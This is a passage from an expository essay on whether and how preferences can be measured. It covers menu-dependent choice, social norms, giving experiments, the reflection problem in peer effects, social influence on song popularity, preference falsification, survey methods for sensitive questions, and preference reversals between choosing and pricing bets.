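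Chernoff's condition is weaker than the weak axiom of revealed preference because it applies to two menus only when one contains the other. Anyone who violates Chernoff's condition therefore violates the weak axiom too, and no complete and transitive ranking of x, y and z fits both of the guest's choices.

Yet nobody at the table would think her confused. The same two choices would be puzzling if she made them alone in her own kitchen. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

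In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If the acquaintance offers her cocaine as well, she stays at home. This also breaks Chernoff's condition, but for a different reason: she learns something about her host from the longer menu. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu.

Bossert and Suzumura show how a single ranking can explain both choices. She likes tea in a house without drugs best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine least. Suppose these have utilities of 10, 6, 2 and 0. Before the offer of cocaine, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the house is free of drugs, so tea has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and she goes. After the offer, she knows people there take cocaine, so tea has a utility of only 2, and she stays at home.

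This is the same problem as the two men and the pizzerias, and an observer can solve it by finding out what she believes. That won't help with the apple, because the guest knows what she is turning down. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether we can describe what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. We can do this for a house without drugs, but not for the last apple, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket.

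### Writing the setting into the option

The usual reply is that the guest never faced the same options twice. Taking the last apple is rude, but taking one of two is not, so we should treat them as different acts. She ranks taking one of several apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Both of her choices follow from this ranking, so Chernoff's condition holds.

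The philosopher John Broome showed why that reply is not enough, using the example of a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday (*Weighing Goods*, 1991). Maurice prefers Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the climb to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector's. Maurice can defend them by saying that staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. He then has four options instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

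The stamp collector can use the same defence and say that owning stamp A when she could have had B is different from owning it when she could have had C. If people may count any difference as part of an option, no choices are inconsistent, and the conditions on preference rule nothing out.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the whole menu becomes part of each option. "An apple from a basket of one apple and ten pears" appears on only one menu. Consistency conditions compare choices from menus that share options. Here no two menus share any, so nobody can violate the conditions. This would make measurement impossible, because a theory that fits every possible set of choices can't predict any of them, and its utilities only record what the person did.

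Redescription therefore needs limits. Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be a good enough reason for Maurice, but it is hard to see why a collector should care which other stamp she turned down. An observer using this rule has to decide what it is reasonable to care about before he can say whether someone's preferences are consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about goals and mistakes. The rule may also be too strict for measurement, since a superstitious collector might really care which stamp she turned down, and her preference would then be odd but not inconsistent.

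Bhattacharyya and colleagues limit redescription in another way, by treating two acts of taking an apple as the same unless they differ in some feature that the person's norm refers to. If the norm is about taking the last fruit of its kind, the number of pears is irrelevant as long as there are several. A guest who takes a pear from a basket of one apple and ten pears, but the apple from a basket of one apple and four pears, is still inconsistent. The method takes the relevant features as given, so an observer must first find out what the norm is, for instance by asking other guests what they consider rude.

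Bossert and Suzumura keep the options as they are but exclude those that a norm forbids. On their account, the guest may prefer an apple to nothing, but good manners forbid her to take the last one, so her choice of nothing isn't evidence of how much she likes apples. This matters to a host who wants to please her. If she would rather have nothing than the last apple, he should leave her alone, but if the norm only stops her from taking it, he can put it on her plate.

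This approach can also be tested, because if two baskets leave her with the same permitted options, she must make the same choice from both. But the test works only if we know the norm independently of her choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow any set of prohibitions, so an observer could claim that some norm forbade everything she did not choose. Any behaviour would then fit, which is Broome's problem again.

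Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object that people sometimes break norms. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, although he would leave the last pear. And some norms do not forbid anything in particular. In a case from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, an arbitrator divides gains between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most he could have had. Suppose the gains add up to 10 and either person could get all of it. The arbitrator gives them 5 each, so both fall 5 short. If the first person could get at most 5, an equal split would give him the most he could get, while the second would still fall 5 short. An arbitrator who wants equal shortfalls will switch to 2.5 and 7.5. This breaks Chernoff's condition, since the equal split is still available, but it would be strange to say that a norm had forbidden it.

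### Choosing against one's own ranking

Manners can also lead a person to take something he likes less. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) describes how Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when another person's happiness makes her happier. She acts from commitment when she does something because she thinks she should, even though another option would leave her better off.

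Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. This annoys the first boy, but when asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the apple he would have chosen. The reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he would then have enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. His annoyance suggests that he wanted the large apple himself and would have left it only out of politeness. An observer who had seen him take the small apple would have wrongly concluded that he was happier with it.

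Sen (1973) had already made this point with the prisoner's dilemma in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Two prisoners may refuse to betray each other because they live by a code of loyalty, even though each would rather go free and leave the other in jail. Someone who inferred their preferences from their silence would wrongly conclude that they cared about each other.

In a 1997 article, Sen added the case of a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't hurry over to claim it herself. Her reaction to the host's decision shows what she likes, just as the boy's annoyance does. Observers can therefore learn something about a person's preferences when someone else decides for her, but they then have to rely on her expression or words, because she has made no choice.

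Economists can reply that the boy does prefer the small apple once he has taken everything into account, including manners. Cserne (2019), in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics*, describes models that do this by giving people utility from following a norm. He accepts that economists can model moral conduct this way and that doing so is sometimes useful. But he doubts that we learn much from the claim that everyone maximises utility everywhere, because the idea then means little. He also thinks it treats tastes and moral views as the same kind of thing, although people treat them differently. Someone who prefers one flavour of ice cream needs no reason, but someone who supports the death penalty may be wrong, and a good argument might change her mind.

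The reply works if a preference is whatever ranks the options overall, but such a ranking need not show what would make people better off. Cserne describes a proposal by Posner and Sunstein to include moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis and measure them by what people would pay. Suppose a woman would pay £20 to protect dolphins because she thinks killing them is wrong. The £20 may accurately measure how she ranks dolphins against money, but she would not necessarily be £20 worse off if the dolphins died. Commitment therefore supports the content claim about wellbeing, but gives no reason to doubt that she has a preference.

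### Giving, taking and not looking

Experiments on giving show how much people's choices can depend on the options available. In 2007, the economist John List gave each person in a pair $5 and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 to share or keep. 71% of dictators gave something. When a second group of dictators could also take up to $1 from the other person, only 35% gave anything. When a third group could take up to $5, 10% gave something, and the average dictator took about $2.50.

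Every dictator who could take money could also still give it. Suppose a man gives $2 in the ordinary game, so he ranks giving $2 above giving nothing. If he gives nothing once he has the option to take $1, he breaks Chernoff's condition, as the dinner guest did. If he takes the dollar instead, he doesn't break it, but he must prefer taking $1 to giving $2, and giving $2 to giving nothing, which would be a strange taste. List compared different groups of people, so his results don't show what any one dictator would have done in both games. But unless the groups happened to differ a great deal, many people must fit one of these two descriptions.

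A norm would explain the results better. Giving nothing is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the ordinary game, but it looks like restraint when he could have taken money. The option of taking may also give dictators information, as the offer of cocaine does, by implying that the other person has no real claim to his $5. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2013 with adults from the general population in Denmark. They made clear who was entitled to the money, and people still gave less often when they could take.

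Nicholas Bardsley also found in 2008 that people gave less when they had the option to take money. He suggested that generosity in the ordinary game may be largely an artefact of the experiment. When a researcher hands people money and asks how much they would like to give away, they may conclude that they are supposed to give some.

A different experiment kept the possible payments the same and changed what people knew about them. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between two options, which paid them and another person as follows.

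| Option | Chooser gets | Other person gets, version 1 | Other person gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When people knew they were playing version 1, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other person would get $5 instead of $1. In a second condition, each version was equally likely, and people could click a button to find out for free which one they had. About 44% did not click. Of everyone in this condition who had version 1, only 38% chose B.

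Someone who prefers $5 each to $6 and $1 has a good reason to click, because she can then choose B in version 1 and A in version 2, where A is better for both people. If she doesn't click, she must pick an option without knowing whom it will hurt. So if 74% of people had wanted a fair result, most of them should have clicked and then chosen B in version 1. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people want to avoid being knowingly unfair, and called the leeway that ignorance gives them "moral wiggle room".

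The original groups were small, with 19 people in the first condition and 16 who had version 1 in the second, but later work supports the main finding. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined 22 studies with more than 6,500 participants. They found that 40% of people avoided information about how their choices affected others, and that the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid this information than when they were given it. That is less than half the 36-point drop in the original experiment. Some people may also leave the button alone out of laziness rather than to have an excuse.

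Given these results, we can't assume that a student who shared equally with her partner in Andreoni and Miller's experiment would refuse to take money from him, or would check whether her choices hurt him.

### From one setting to another

An observer can still measure preferences relative to a setting. He can ask whether someone prefers an apple to nothing at this table, with these people and this basket. Her choices there may be complete, transitive and easy to predict. To apply the result at another table, he has to know how much of it depends on the apple and how much on the company.

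An observer can sometimes separate a guest's taste for fruit from her reluctance to take the last piece. Suppose she values a mango at 9, an apple at 4 and a pear at 3, and subtracts 5 from the value of any fruit that is the last of its kind. If the basket holds two apples and several pears, she takes an apple. If it holds one apple and several pears, the apple is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her, so she takes a pear. If there is also a single mango, it is worth 9 − 5 = 4, so she takes the mango. These four numbers predict her choice from any basket of these fruits, and the predictions could turn out to be wrong. If she later took the last apple when there were still several pears, no single penalty for taking the last fruit would explain both choices.

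Rudeness might subtract nothing from an option's value to her at her sister's house, and 20 at her employer's. The observer would then need to measure this penalty again, but he could keep the values of the fruit, provided that company doesn't change how much she likes each one. He can test this by comparing her choices in both places from baskets with plenty of everything, where the norm has no effect. If she takes apples at her sister's and pears at her employer's, something other than this norm is affecting her choice. She may enjoy different food in different company, and have no general ranking of apples and pears that applies in both places.

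To predict behaviour outside the laboratory from the taking games, an observer would have to vary the options in the same way and find out which ones people consider mean. The builder's case is harder because the extra money she pays depends on one electrician and one night. An observer can't learn about it from her dealings with other electricians, and the extra payments may end when that electrician retires.

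The strong thesis is therefore right that the options alone are not enough to show what a choice means, but an observer who can vary the setting can often work out what the setting contributes. He can't do this if the setting never varies. Suppose a lodger always eats at her landlady's table, where the basket never holds more than one apple, and she always leaves it. She may dislike apples, or she may think it rude to take the last one, and watching more dinners won't show which. The observer could ask her, but if the landlady is listening, she may give a polite answer instead of a true one.

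## Social influence and concealed preferences

Other people can change both what a person prefers and what she is willing to show. Suppose a lodger tells her landlady that she doesn't care for apples. She may be hiding her taste for them, in which case her answer is false. But after ten years of dinners without apples, she may have lost the taste. Her answer would then be true, though she might have given a different one after ten years in another house.

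### Why people in groups behave alike

Teenagers whose classmates read a lot tend to read a lot themselves. They may be copying their classmates or borrowing books from their classmates' parents. Alternatively, they may share an inspiring teacher or come from bookish families who chose the same school, in which case each pupil would have read just as much with different classmates.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls copying an endogenous effect because a behaviour responds to the same behaviour in others. Borrowing is an exogenous effect because it depends on a characteristic of the classmates, not on how much they read. Economists call the influence of shared teachers and similar families a correlated effect. In the version he published in 1993, Manski showed that data on behaviour may not distinguish copying from borrowing even without correlated effects.

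Let y be the hours a pupil reads each week and x the hours her parents read, and let ȳ and x̄ be the averages for her class. Then

y = α + βȳ + γx̄ + δx + u,

where β measures copying, γ the influence of classmates' parents and δ the influence of her own parents. The last term, u, covers everything else and averages zero. If we average both sides over the class and solve for ȳ, we get

ȳ = (α + (γ + δ)x̄) / (1 − β).

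The class's average reading therefore depends only on x̄, and we can substitute it into the first equation:

y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βδ)/(1 − β)]·x̄ + δx + u.

Researchers can estimate δ and the whole coefficient on x̄ from the data, but they can't tell how much of that coefficient comes from β and how much from γ. Suppose δ is 1 and α is 0. If pupils copy each other with β = 0.5 and other pupils' parents have no direct effect (γ = 0), the coefficient is (0 + 0.5)/0.5 = 1. If nobody copies (β = 0) and γ = 1, it is also 1. In both cases, a girl whose parents read for 3 hours will read for 7 hours in a class where parents average 4, and for 5 hours in a class where they average 2.

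Manski called this the reflection problem. He compared it to watching a person and his mirror image move together and trying to work out which causes the other to move.

The answer matters to a school that wants to start a reading club. Suppose half the class joins, and the club itself makes each member read two hours more. If nobody copies, the other pupils read as much as before. If pupils copy each other with β = 0.5, everyone also reads more by half the rise in the class average. The average then rises by two hours, so the other pupils read one hour more and the members three.

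Influence is even harder to detect if the observer does not know whom people compare themselves with. Manski imagines a researcher who knows students' ability and ethnicity. If she assumes that students follow others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will be consistent with pure imitation and no direct effect of ability. If she assumes that they follow everyone of their own ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity may also affect them directly, the same data will be consistent with no imitation. Manski thinks this is why economists and sociologists can go on disagreeing so sharply about social influence.

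### Separating copying from its alternatives

Randomly assigning university roommates rules out the possibility that they are alike because they chose each other. But a student is still exposed to her roommate's habits and background together, so random assignment alone doesn't separate their effects. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) notes that few methods do, and proposes one that assumes unpredictable events in each person's life are independent.

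For example, one roommate may catch a cold and the other may fall out with her tutor. If they ignore each other's study habits, the part of their study time that their backgrounds don't explain will be uncorrelated. If each follows the other with β = 0.5, the correlation will be 2β/(1 + β²) = 0.8. The events that affect each roommate must be independent, because a burst pipe that keeps both awake could also produce a correlation.

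Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2009), in *Identification of peer effects through social networks*, developed another way to separate the effects, using friendships. Suppose Ann is friends with Bob and Bob is friends with Cat, but Ann and Cat never meet. If Cat's parents read more and Ann then reads more, she is probably responding to Bob's reading, since she has no contact with Cat's family. With the numbers used above, six more hours of reading by Cat's parents would add one hour to Ann's reading if friends copy each other, and nothing if they only borrow books from their friends' parents.

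This works only if the observer can rule out other links between Ann and Cat, such as a good local library. It also works badly when nearly everyone is friends with everyone else. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) explains that in dense networks the averages for different people's friends become too similar to compare. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) likewise warns that friends of friends are "not a panacea". Another difficulty is that people choose their friends. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) deals with this by using an initial random grouping to study the friendships that form afterwards.

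We could know β exactly and still not know why Ann follows Bob. *Peer Effects in Networks*, a survey of this research by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, concludes that networks generally solve the reflection problem but that the motives behind the influence generally remain unidentified. Ann may have a preference for conformity and want to be like Bob. Or she may have no such preference and follow him because she trusts his advice about which books are good, or because she enjoys a book more when she can discuss it with him.

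### The same songs in different worlds

An experimenter can also create several copies of a society and see whether the same things become popular in each. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. After rating a song from one to five stars, a visitor could download it for free.

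The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. They randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and the eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first.

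*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the main results in figures. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality and would be 0 if every song had the same number of downloads. The last column shows the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two groups of visitors.

| Visitors | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share |
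|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 1, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Experiment 2, counts shown | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

The average song had a share of about 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 percentage points is large. The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. According to a 2007 article by Watts, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Salganik and colleagues suggest that when people influence each other, markets do not simply add up people's existing preferences.

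The visitors' tastes in music may still have been the same in every world. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If 40% of listeners download a song, it will get 40 downloads in a world where 100 people try it and 20 in a world where 50 people do, even though people like it equally in both. The evidence is indirect. It comes from the independent group, where the songs people tended to click on were not the ones they tended to download after listening, and from a model that reproduces the overall results. A more direct test would compare how often people download the same song after hearing it in a world where it is popular and in one where it is not.

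The differences between worlds may also have been temporary. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The later half matched the independent group's ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the other world, a song that was not particularly popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won in every other world.

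Van de Rijt explains why a misleading early lead usually shrinks. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but 95% of the first hundred happen to choose A. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the next hundred will choose A. Its overall share is then 75%, so only 45% of the hundred after that will choose it. To keep its initial 95% share, A would need a crowd so persuasive that 95% of new people also chose A.

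In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) describe an experiment with 12,207 people in which they reversed songs' download counts, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular one, and so on down the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But van de Rijt's reanalysis shows that, among the second half of the visitors who came after the swap, the best song was again ahead of the worst in both worlds where the counts were reversed, by 75 downloads to 74 and by 99 to 58. He also ran longer experiments with seven pairs of options, including wallpapers, songs and election candidates. In every trial, the option that most people chose when deciding alone eventually took the lead. However, his argument applies only where unpopular options stay available, and a shop may stop stocking a record before its listeners find it.

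### Sour grapes and stable tastes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable. It is about what he called adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning through experience. A woman who has lived in the city and the country and now prefers the country has learned from experience, and should still prefer it if her options change again. An adaptive preference tends to change back when the options do. For example, a woman whose local university doesn't admit women may have no wish to study, become eager when it starts admitting them, and lose interest if it stops.

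An observer can measure an adaptive preference as accurately as any other. Elster objected to using such preferences to decide what is good for people. A planner who considers only how well people's preferences are satisfied will see no loss in excluding women who have stopped wanting to study, even if they stopped because they were excluded.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took nearly the opposite view in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977). They proposed that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and that changes in behaviour come from changes in prices, incomes, skills and knowledge. On their account, a person uses records and concert tickets, along with her time and musical understanding, to produce what she ultimately wants, the enjoyment of music.

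Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment, an hour's walk gives her 1.5, and practice eventually raises the opera to 2. She will walk at first and later go to the opera. She has wanted as much enjoyment as possible throughout and has become better at getting it from opera, though it will look as if her taste has changed. Social influence can work similarly. The download counts may have helped visitors find songs they liked without changing what they liked.

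Stigler and Becker assumed that tastes were stable, without claiming they could prove it, because they thought the assumption would lead economists to better explanations. Anyone can explain a change in behaviour by saying that tastes have changed. Their own approach has a similar weakness, since anyone can also say that an unobserved skill has changed. Economists can test that explanation by measuring the skill separately, for instance by checking whether the opera-goer can now follow a melody she used to miss. Hirschman wrote *Against Parsimony* partly in reply to Stigler and Becker, objecting that they left out changes in people's values.

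### Saying what others want to hear

In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line, after they had heard five to eight others give the same wrong answer. The others were working for Asch. Van de Rijt reports that people repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Asch also found that people conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many of them had seen the lines correctly.

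The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for expressing a preference other than one's own because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people choosing a public position weigh what it will achieve, how others will treat them, and how much they mind being untrue to themselves. Suppose a civil servant who dislikes her government has to decide whether to sign a petition supporting it. Her signature won't affect policy. Signing would lower her utility by 3 units because she minds lying, and refusing would lower it by 5 because she would lose promotions, so she signs. If the penalty for refusing fell to 2, she would refuse, although her opinion of the government would be the same.

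In a 1991 article about the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran showed how little a count of protesters may reveal about people's preferences. He imagined ten citizens who will each protest once enough others do. The first needs nobody else. The second and third will join when 20% of the population is protesting, the fourth at 30%, and so on up to the ninth at 80%, while the tenth will join only if everyone else does. The first citizen therefore protests alone. But if the second becomes slightly braver and will join at 10%, he brings in the third, who brings in the fourth, and so on until open opposition has risen from 10% to 90%.

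People who hide their views also mislead each other. Social norms in Saudi Arabia required a woman to get approval from a male guardian, typically her husband or father, before taking a job, and in 2017 less than 15% of women and girls over 15 were in the labour market (J-PAL, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*). *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied 500 married men there. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed.

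The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, although signing up was costly to them. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the actual level of support were more likely to choose a job outside the home over one they could do at home.

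An observer who looked only at what the men did before the experiment would have underestimated their support for working women. But the experiment doesn't prove that each man had a fixed opinion he was afraid to act on, because some may have taken other men's support as evidence that women's work outside the home is good for families, and so become more favourable themselves. Survey results also depend on which opinion is measured. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, found much the same underestimation of support for women's employment, but markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on the family.

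### Questions that hide the answer

People may falsify their answers even when nobody threatens them. In their Music Lab research, Salganik and colleagues asked visitors how well they knew several bands, including a made-up one called Peter on Fire. About 14% claimed to have heard of it, and another 2% claimed to know it pretty well. The researchers attributed these claims to a wish to give a desirable answer, though some visitors may have confused the band with a real one.

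When an honest answer could be embarrassing or dangerous, researchers can use a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the researchers. A random half of the sample sees four harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I would vote for the opposition". If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.8, the difference of 0.7 means that about 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

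This secrecy makes the estimate imprecise. If people's counts typically vary by about 1 around the average and there are 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of 2 points, so the list is more accurate only if many people would lie when asked directly. In "When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias", Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined the existing list experiments and found that such lying typically shifts the results by less than 10 points.

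List experiments can also be biased. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals this by answering "five", so she may answer "four" instead. The extra statement may make people read the other four differently, and careless people may give higher numbers because the list is longer.

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomised response, another way to protect people, in 1965. In a later version, each person secretly rolls a die, then answers "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully on any other number. If a share π of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π. If 40% answer yes, the estimate of π is (0.40 − 1/6)/(4/6) = 0.35.

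This calculation assumes that everyone follows the rules. People who roll a one may refuse to answer yes when that answer is embarrassing and untrue of them. If everyone in that position answered no instead, only 29% of all respondents would answer yes, and the same formula would give an estimate of 19% instead of 35%. Other people may misunderstand the instructions or suspect a trick.

Researchers can sometimes check these methods against a known result. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure. List experiments came closer, and randomised response came closer still. Both methods estimate how common a vote or opinion is in a group, but researchers can't use them to learn how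 a particular person voted.

### Whether there is a private preference to find

Kuran's theory assumes that people have private preferences underneath their public ones. The civil servant knows what she thinks of her government, so an observer only has to make it safe for her to tell him. Secrecy won't help with Stigler and Becker's opera-goer, because she isn't hiding anything. An observer has to measure her skills and what she knows about music to discover the stable taste Stigler and Becker attribute to her.

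When someone has an adaptive preference, her honest answer shows what she wants now but not what she would want if she had more options, which she may not know herself. To find out, an observer would need to see what happens when her options change. Concealment and adaptation can also occur together. Kuran thought that when people conceal their opinions for long enough, others stop hearing the arguments for those opinions and may stop holding them.

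Some preferences may exist only because of an institution, with no truer preference concealed beneath them. Katznelson and Weingast, in *Intersections Between Historical and Rational Choice Institutionalism*, distinguish preferences that a theorist attributes to people, preferences that history causes, and preferences that an institution induces. For example, people who want a career in the United States Congress want to be re-elected because they have to win elections to stay there. Without Congress, a congresswoman would have no preference about re-election. An observer could still measure the preference she has, and might explain it by a more general wish for power or public service.

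What people choose on their own still depends on the setting, although researchers who study social influence often treat it as their real preference, as when they call a song good because the independent group downloaded it. Krumme and colleagues found that even without download counts, visitors were more likely to try songs near the top of the column. The songs were in random order, so none gained an advantage overall, but the layout of the page still affected which songs each visitor heard, and so which ones she could come to like.

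## Preferences produced by the question

The layout of a web page affected which songs visitors came to like. Surveys and experiments may likewise produce the preferences that researchers want to measure. Sceptics argue that researchers can measure a quantity only if it exists before they start, and that many people put their answer together when someone asks. They conclude that in these cases there was nothing to measure.

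The sceptic's argument goes from the stability claim to the existence claim, and this step is weaker than it looks. Few people know the product of 17 and 23 by heart, so a pupil who answers "391" has probably just worked it out. Her answer is new, but it shows an ability she already had. Similarly, a man who has never compared two holidays may quickly choose the one with less driving because he has hated driving for years. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if the question determines the answer and the person's earlier attitudes contribute little. To find out whether that is true, researchers have to see how answers vary.

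### Why answers change

Suppose a woman tells one interviewer that she would pay £10 for a boat trip and tells another that she would pay £15. She may have changed her mind, but there are three other explanations. She may have no view on the matter, in which case her answers are called non-attitudes. She may have a settled view but report it carelessly, which is plain error. Or she may have a constructed preference, formed from whatever the question brings to mind. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

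| | Same question again | Different way of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers agree only by chance | Answers are unrelated |
| Plain error | Answers scatter around one value | Answers scatter around the same value |
| Constructed preference | Answers may agree closely | Answers shift in a predictable direction |

In practice, someone with no view may tick the first box every time, which makes their answers look stable. A biased procedure can also shift the answers of people whose views are settled, so a predictable shift does not prove that respondents constructed their preferences.

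### Opinions about public policy

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had picked a side at random.

Gradual changes of opinion could not explain this. If people's views had drifted, their second answers would have predicted their third better than their first answers did, but both predicted the third equally well. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. This explanation almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the answers to other questions slightly less well, probably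 because a few people had really changed their minds.

A simplified calculation shows how few opinions this implies. Let s be the share of people with a fixed opinion, and suppose everyone else is equally likely to take either side. Then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65,

so s = 0.3, and 70% of people have no opinion on the typical question. For housing and power, Converse put the share with a real opinion below 20%.

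Reporting errors could produce the same figures. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, opinions are evenly split, and each person reports the wrong one with probability e. The share of people who take the same side in two interviews is (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.65 when e is about 0.23. Both accounts then predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side in all three interviews. Their predictions differ clearly only over more interviews. After ten, about 30% of people would never have switched sides on Converse's account, compared with only 8% if everyone had an opinion and made errors.

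Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the instability. Converse had already considered this possibility, and found that people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it. A question that gets stable answers from interested people is not simply a bad question, though those people may also be better at making sense of a vague one.

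People can express opinions they did not have before they were asked. George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

People with conflicting views can also give unstable answers. A man may want the government to build houses because rents are high, but also think officials waste money. His answer depends on which thought comes to mind first. He constructs it each time, but from views he already holds, so many answers together would show which way he leans. In 1987, researchers asked Americans what they had been thinking about when they answered policy questions, and many mentioned considerations on both sides.

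### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Experiments with gambles provide clearer evidence that the method of asking matters. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One pair consisted of a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and gave the lowest price they would sell it for.

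The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

If people had no preferences and answered at random, both kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of the pairs of answers were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1% were reversals in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether error alone could explain the results. In their model, p is the probability that someone really prefers the safe bet, and people make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Under these assumptions, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the frequencies of the four combinations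 of choice and price. This can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even if p were one half, the model would predict that both kinds of reversal are equally common, contrary to the result of the first experiment.

In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every decision three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed every time they chose the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times but had priced the long shot higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safe bet.

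Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and then adjust it downwards too little. People who choose between two bets can compare them feature by feature and have no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the size of the prize had almost no effect on which bet they chose. Differences in possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

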